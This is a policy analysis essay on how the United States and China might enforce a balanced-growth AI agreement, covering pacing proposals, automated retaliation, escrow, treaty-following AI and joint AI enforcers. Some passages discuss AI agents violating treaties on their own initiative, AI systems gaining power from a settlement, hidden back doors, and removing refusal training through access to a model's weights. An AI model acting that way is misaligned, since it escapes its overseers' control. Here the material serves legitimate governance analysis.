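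In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that exposed data centres invite a surprise attack or seizure. A government that fears losing them may rush to use them first. Missiles on submarines do not create that pressure, because they can survive an attack.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it contradicts the understanding Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. It would also make false alarms extremely dangerous. If the system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be 70 percent. Reducing that to 5 percent would require a monthly chance of about 1 in 2,300.

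The two sides would be more sensible to automate only responses they can undo. A missing message could shut down chips for a day while officials investigate, so a false alarm would lose a day's work. The shutdown would fail if the cheater had secretly disabled the mechanism, so the injured government would still need a slower, more forceful response in reserve.

### Slowing growth itself

The remaining remedy is to slow AI progress so that governments have more time. Plan A limits economic growth to one doubling a year, which is still fast by ordinary standards. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a different approach that doesn't require a treaty. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists the proposal's three stages: independent evaluators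 inside companies, then coordination among laboratories in democracies, and eventually some coordination that includes China.

On 30 November Amodei followed this with an outline for American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks before training or using an advanced model internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
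- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A powerful new model could not help develop its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

A wait of a fixed number of days sets a company back further as growth speeds up. If a 90-day wait stopped all progress at one company, a rival that did not wait would gain about a third in relative capability if capability doubled every seven months, and nearly eightfold if it doubled every month. The actual rule would set the company back less, since older models could continue the research. But as *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, points out, every company and country is under pressure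 not to slow down alone.

Amodei would use up some of America's lead on the delay while trying to lengthen that lead. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres. This is nearly the opposite of balanced growth, in which both countries would agree to keep the gap steady. When Amodei first called for pacing, Beijing rejected any attempt to curb its technology, and Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reports.

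Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insists on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

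An American slowdown may shrink the US lead over China less than expected. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would also slow China, whose companies build on American models. Kokotajlo now thinks Washington should regulate its own companies first and then invite Beijing to match the rules. But China could match them only if it could check that American companies obeyed, which may be hard even for American inspectors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that laboratories have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

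If both countries adopted the waiting period, it could work well for balanced growth because it would give the other side a fixed time to react, like the four months' notice that the 1936 naval treaty required for changed designs. It would not stop a government from cheating in secret, and a slower agreed pace lets a cheater pull ahead sooner, as explained earlier. To protect the balance, a slowdown therefore has to limit both the stock of computers and how companies use them.

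### Whether governments could still slow down later

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argued in August that a government that waits for clearer danger before accepting any of these burdens might by then be unable to act. The paper sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could overcome a refusal of inspections or a weak system of penalties, but they would find it difficult to recover chips that had spread too widely, and almost impossible to undo advances in algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model.

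Barnett cites estimates that progress in algorithms cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The secret project described earlier, which needs 100,000 chips today, would need about 400 in five years at the low rate and fewer than 30 in two years at the high one.

Training a model is also much easier to control than using it. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few can run it afterwards. Companies make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A checkpoint therefore has to come before the dangerous training run. If both powers pause after one of them has trained a system that can automate AI research, the other cannot verify that it has been deleted.

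Nobody knows where these points of no return lie, so Barnett recommends starting early to track chips, keep their production concentrated, develop monitoring equipment and share information about data centres and AI capabilities with China. The paper is mainly about stopping dangerous AI, but balanced growth needs most of the same tools. The full report by Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability. The two governments could begin by exchanging the locations of their largest data centres, which satellites can already see.

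## Other ways to enforce the same deal

Under balanced growth, the two rivals would have to enforce the deal themselves, even if each government knew where all the other's data centres were, and each could do so only while it stayed strong enough. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* lists other methods: renegotiation in stages, AI systems that bind the government that built them, a jointly built enforcer, and gradual merging. Some of these could replace a balance of forces, while others work only if one already exists.

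### Renegotiating in stages

Two powers could begin with a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and commit to negotiating over the rest near the end of that period. A short-term deal limits how much either side might regret, since neither government knows how its country's values will change or how far to trust AI advice it doesn't fully understand.

Forethought's example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years. The signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be, and the review provision arguably made the treaty possible. But the provision was only for a review, and the treaty did not lapse after 30 years.

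A deal that lapses is riskier because each side's next share depends on how strong it is then. In the earlier example, two powers with logarithmic values divide 10,000 units, and each gets its minimum plus half the surplus. A permanent deal at even odds gives each 5,000. Suppose they instead sign a short deal and divide the 10,000 units when it ends. By then one power has pulled ahead, and at the start each is equally likely to be the one that does.

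| Leader's chance of winning a race when the deal ends | Leader's new share | Other side's new share | Value of the staged deal to each side at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 70% | 5,308 | 4,692 | 4,990 |
| 90% | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |

Even the last row is far better than an immediate race, which is worth 100 units to each side. But it is less than half as good as a permanent deal.

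An expiry date also encourages both sides to race for a stronger bargaining position, which can make the original deal unravel. The temptation is weakest when the two sides are near parity. A government that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent gains only about 106 units in the new talks, while one that raises it from 90 to 99 percent gains about 2,570. Staged renegotiation therefore depends on a balance of forces and can't replace it. The two governments could reduce the temptation further by keeping the old shares in force until both accept new ones, although a power with a decisive advantage could ignore that rule.

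### Machines bound to retaliate

After a violation, the injured side may have good reason not to carry out its threat, for example because it fears a race more than falling behind. Forethought suggests that each power could hand the decision to an AI system programmed to retaliate even when retaliation no longer makes sense. The Soviet Union had a crude version called Dead Hand, meant to launch nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI system could also respond to small violations with small punishments.

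The threat would then no longer depend on the nerve of whoever was in office. But the system would still need the means to retaliate, so it supports a balance of forces instead of replacing it.

The system also works only if the rival believes in it. If the rival suspects that it is a bluff, or that its owner can switch it off, the threat deters no better than an ordinary one. The rival's inspectors would have to establish how the software would behave in a crisis that had never happened. But the more they learned about how it detects violations, the more easily their government could design one it would miss.

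Two such systems could also make conflicting commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, that commit to bargaining rules before they negotiate. If Alice commits to demanding 50 percent of a resource and Bob commits to demanding 70 percent, they cannot agree, and each turns to its fallback, which may be to fight. Alice could instead make a conditional commitment, such as demanding everything if it can prove that Bob will give in and otherwise accepting no less than half. Such rules work only if each agent can verify what the other has committed to.

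A commenter on the model proposes a way to limit the losses from small conflicts. Each side would reduce the other's share to what its own demand left over, then cut it by another half point for every point its own final share fell short of that demand. Two sides that each demanded 51 percent would both end up with 47, so two governments whose systems interpreted a growth limit slightly differently would lose little. Two demands for 60 percent would leave each side with 20, and two demands for two-thirds would leave both with nothing.

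False alarms are more dangerous because no person would be there to stop the response. Suppose one system wrongly detects 2 percentage points of excess growth, and the two systems then retaliate in turn, each time by 1.2 times the previous amount. After ten responses, which might take machines only minutes, the retaliation would exceed 12 points. If each response were 0.8 times as large as the last, it would shrink to about 0.2 points, but a punishment smaller than the violation may not deter cheating. To punish harshly without setting off a spiral, each system would have to recognise a justified punishment and leave it unanswered, so both would need to identify the same side as the first to break the rules.

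### Penalties for one's own side

Retaliation can't deter a government that is certain to win, but a penalty imposed by its own machines might. The penalty would have to be very large. A power that holds 5,000 of 10,000 units and could seize the rest will comply only if breaking the deal would destroy more than half of its holdings after the seizure. This is true whether the power values units linearly or logarithmically.

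Patell and Guest (2026) reach a similar result in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. In their basic model, the assurance is credible only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Spending money in advance to show goodwill doesn't work, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

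One way to create such a penalty is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that their owner forfeits if it breaks its promise. However, a deposit that looks huge today may be trivial after years of rapid growth. In Forethought's example, each power owns 10 units now and could later gain 5,000 by breaking the deal, so even a deposit of everything it owns now would equal only a five-hundredth of that gain. Computing capacity is a promising deposit because it could stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner went on using it. A country could keep many of its chips abroad, where the host could seize or destroy them, and run them remotely. A country with a decisive advantage might try to take its chips back by force, but it would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time.

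Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would lock or destroy a country's AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure if it struck first. They compare it to the snapback sanctions on Iran, which returned automatically unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. If someone can halt the penalty, a dominant state may find a way to do so. If nobody can, a false alarm could cripple an innocent country. A rival would also have a strong incentive to forge evidence of a first strike, since the penalty could disarm its opponent.

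"Active shields" would be weapons designed to fire only in response to aggression. It is hard to build a machine that detects aggression when both sides may want to deceive it. A missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace would be simpler, since it only has to track its own position. But it would be useless for retaliation, so a country could not restrict its whole deterrent this way.

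AI systems could also refuse to help break a deal. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a designated treaty. They argue that agents loyal to a government but indifferent to the law would make even an honest government harder to trust. Such agents might violate a treaty on their own initiative to help their government, and other countries could not tell whether anyone had ordered the violation. They would also be less likely than human officials to leak the violation or to fear prosecution. *Law-Following AI 3* likewise argues that a party that cannot show its agents will comply will struggle to find others willing to sign an agreement.

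Patell and Guest identify obstacles to relying on refusal. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A government could also keep an unrestricted model secret, or use a restricted one to help build an unrestricted successor.

If these devices worked perfectly, they could replace a balance of forces. Aarne and Petrie distinguish balance-of-power guarantees, which stop any state from getting too far ahead, from sovereignty guarantees, which let a state pull ahead as long as it does not threaten the others' security. A leading state would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee. A trailing state has reason to refuse one, because if an unforeseen weapon appeared years later, it would be too weak to demand new terms. The guarantee would also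 protect only the trailing state's independence, not the share of future resources that the deal was supposed to secure for it.

### An enforcer both sides build

Forethought also suggests that the United States and China could jointly create an impartial military, run by AI systems bound to enforce the deal. The historical objection to a world police force is that one side could take control of it. A force strong enough to discipline a great power would be so valuable to control that each side would try to infiltrate it, bribe its commanders or influence its orders.

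AI could solve this problem only under demanding conditions. Both governments would have to be able to verify what the system would do, including in untested situations. The system would have to be free of back doors hidden by either government, and it would have to be impossible for anyone to alter later, even when it needed to be replaced. The force would also have to protect its factories, power supply and communications, because a government that couldn't corrupt it might still be able to shut it down.

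A more modest enforcer could be built into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the security device discussed earlier as a trusted third party between states, but its enclosure would have to resist tampering by highly motivated governments. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong. The devices would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, cryptographically signed the change. A state that wanted to leave would have to start producing unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react. Such an enforcer seems more plausible than a joint army, and capturing it would be less disastrous, but it could only block computations, not stop an invasion.

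A balance would also make a neutral joint army more practical. If each power has 100 units of force, a joint army of 30 would give whichever side it joined an advantage of 130 to 100. If one power had 200 units and the other 100, the army would need more than 100 to help the weaker side overtake the stronger. An army able to defeat both powers together would need more than 200 units even if each power had only 100, and that would be enough for anyone who captured it to dominate the world.

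Neither government is close to building even the modest version. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the new American process for evaluating AI systems as voluntary, contested and incomplete. In China, many agencies have a stake in AI safety, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems.

### Merging

Two powers that merged some of their functions would have less to enforce. The countries that formed the European Union gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, for many members, currencies. One explicit aim was to become so dependent on one another that conflict would be harder to imagine.

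Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China develop frontier AI together. They consider disarmament unrealistic because a country that gives up advanced AI also loses medical advances and economic growth, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools. An AI model is easier to share than a missile, since its owner can copy it at almost no cost and still use the original. But neither country could trust a promise to share, because the other might keep its best model secret and share a worse one.

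They would therefore combine two leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and China's DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the new laboratory and give it more computing capacity than any other. As long as it stayed ahead of the rest, each country would know it had access to the best models. The laboratory would adapt each base model into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the capacity for running models roughly equally, since having the same model would be of little use to a country that could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

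Goldstein and Salib present this as a way to preserve the existing balance of power. It would still be a large concession by the United States, whose companies lead in computing capacity. The proposal also doesn't fully solve the problem of trust, because researchers could take what they learned to a secret national project. That project would start at the frontier and need only a small further advance to overtake the joint laboratory. The two governments would still have to look for such projects, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that their chip devices could help.

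### An end to competition for hard power

*Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 essay, makes the most ambitious case for an AI enforcer. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining power may fight a rising one while it still can. The essay predicts that competition for control of the future will end, either because one power outgrows the rest or because all the powers agree to hand their means of force to a single AI-run authority.

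The argument starts from Fearon's point that war is destructive, so both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting. This applies even if their goals are incompatible, because they could settle the dispute with a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose one side has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. On average, it would get 48% of the prize by fighting and 60% through the lottery. The essay makes an exception for a party that values its rival's losses for their own sake. Leaders who would personally profit from war are a more realistic exception.

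The next premise is that states fail to reach these settlements because they cannot trust one another's promises or safely reveal private information. Within a country, the government enforces contracts. The American states created a federal government with power over themselves, but rival powers have never had a global institution they could trust in this way. The American precedent is mixed, since eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861 and the federal government had to fight a civil war to keep them.

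The essay argues that AI could be the missing enforcer. An AI system that controlled weapons might offer strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. The essay concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not reveal how it will behave, and that someone could subtly sabotage a successor that the parties trained together, but argues that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. They could also inspect one another's models and keep the weights in joint custody, which they cannot do with human minds.

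The last premise is that leaders would trust such systems. According to the essay, AI will by then run much of the economy and the armed forces, so leaders will already rely on the systems that recommend a deal. But a president who trusts American AI systems would still have to trust an enforcer that China helped to build. The systems recommending the deal might also gain power from it.

If all these premises hold, small agreements could quickly grow into a comprehensive and permanent one, because each party would rather give up its hard power for good than face future challenges. The parties would then not need to maintain a balance of forces.

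However, the essay acknowledges that one side might win before anyone trusts such an enforcer. A commenter argues that rising stakes could make the uncertainty intolerable and lead to war, and that the essay needs to explain why AI would improve coordination faster than it increases the risk of someone taking everything. The essay correctly notes that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate, but this does not settle which effect would be stronger.

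A permanent settlement could also entrench whoever held power at the time. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders instead of to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could permanently take everyone else's resources. A balance between two oppressive governments might be little better at first, but later generations could still change it.

### Balance as a bridge

A balance could protect both powers while they develop a stronger form of enforcement. Plan A takes this approach by having governments share a limit on AI capability until they can hand control of nuclear weapons to AI systems they trust. In Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, human leaders would still make policy after the handover, but an AI system would refuse to launch the missiles for someone attempting a coup. The peace would then depend much less on either country's willingness to retaliate.

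The value of this bridge depends on how quickly enforcement improves. If trusted enforcement becomes available at a rate of r per year and one side achieves a breakout at a rate of b, the chance that enforcement comes first is

r / (r + b)

To take invented rates for illustration, if r is 15 percent and b is 10 percent, enforcement has a 60 percent chance of coming first. If a balance reduces b to 3 percent, the chance rises to 83 percent. But if work on enforcement slows so much that r falls to 2 percent, the chance is only 40 percent even with the balance. A balance therefore gains little if nobody uses the time to develop a better way to enforce the deal.

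The approaching handover is itself dangerous. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that the distribution of hard power at the time of the settlement will determine the whole future. Each side would therefore have an extreme incentive to get ahead just before the handover, as it would before a staged deal expired, but a side that fell behind would have no later round in which to recover. The two powers could reduce this incentive by agreeing on their permanent shares early, while the odds are close to even, and leaving only the method of enforcement for later.

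If trusted enforcement never arrives, the balance has to last indefinitely. With a breakout rate of only 3 percent a year, it would have about a 50 percent chance of failing within 23 years. The rate would probably rise as better software made secret projects smaller and harder to find.

As the balance became less reliable, governments might hand control to AI systems they didn't yet trust, or attack while they still had a chance of winning. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A's cautious decade as a way of "keeping the whole thing reversible", but handing over nuclear weapons too early might be impossible to reverse. The two governments would do better to agree in advance on what happens if the systems are not ready by the planned date. For example, they could leave the capability limit unchanged and stop adding chips, so that the time available to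 answer a breakout would shrink more slowly while they kept trying to get the systems ready.
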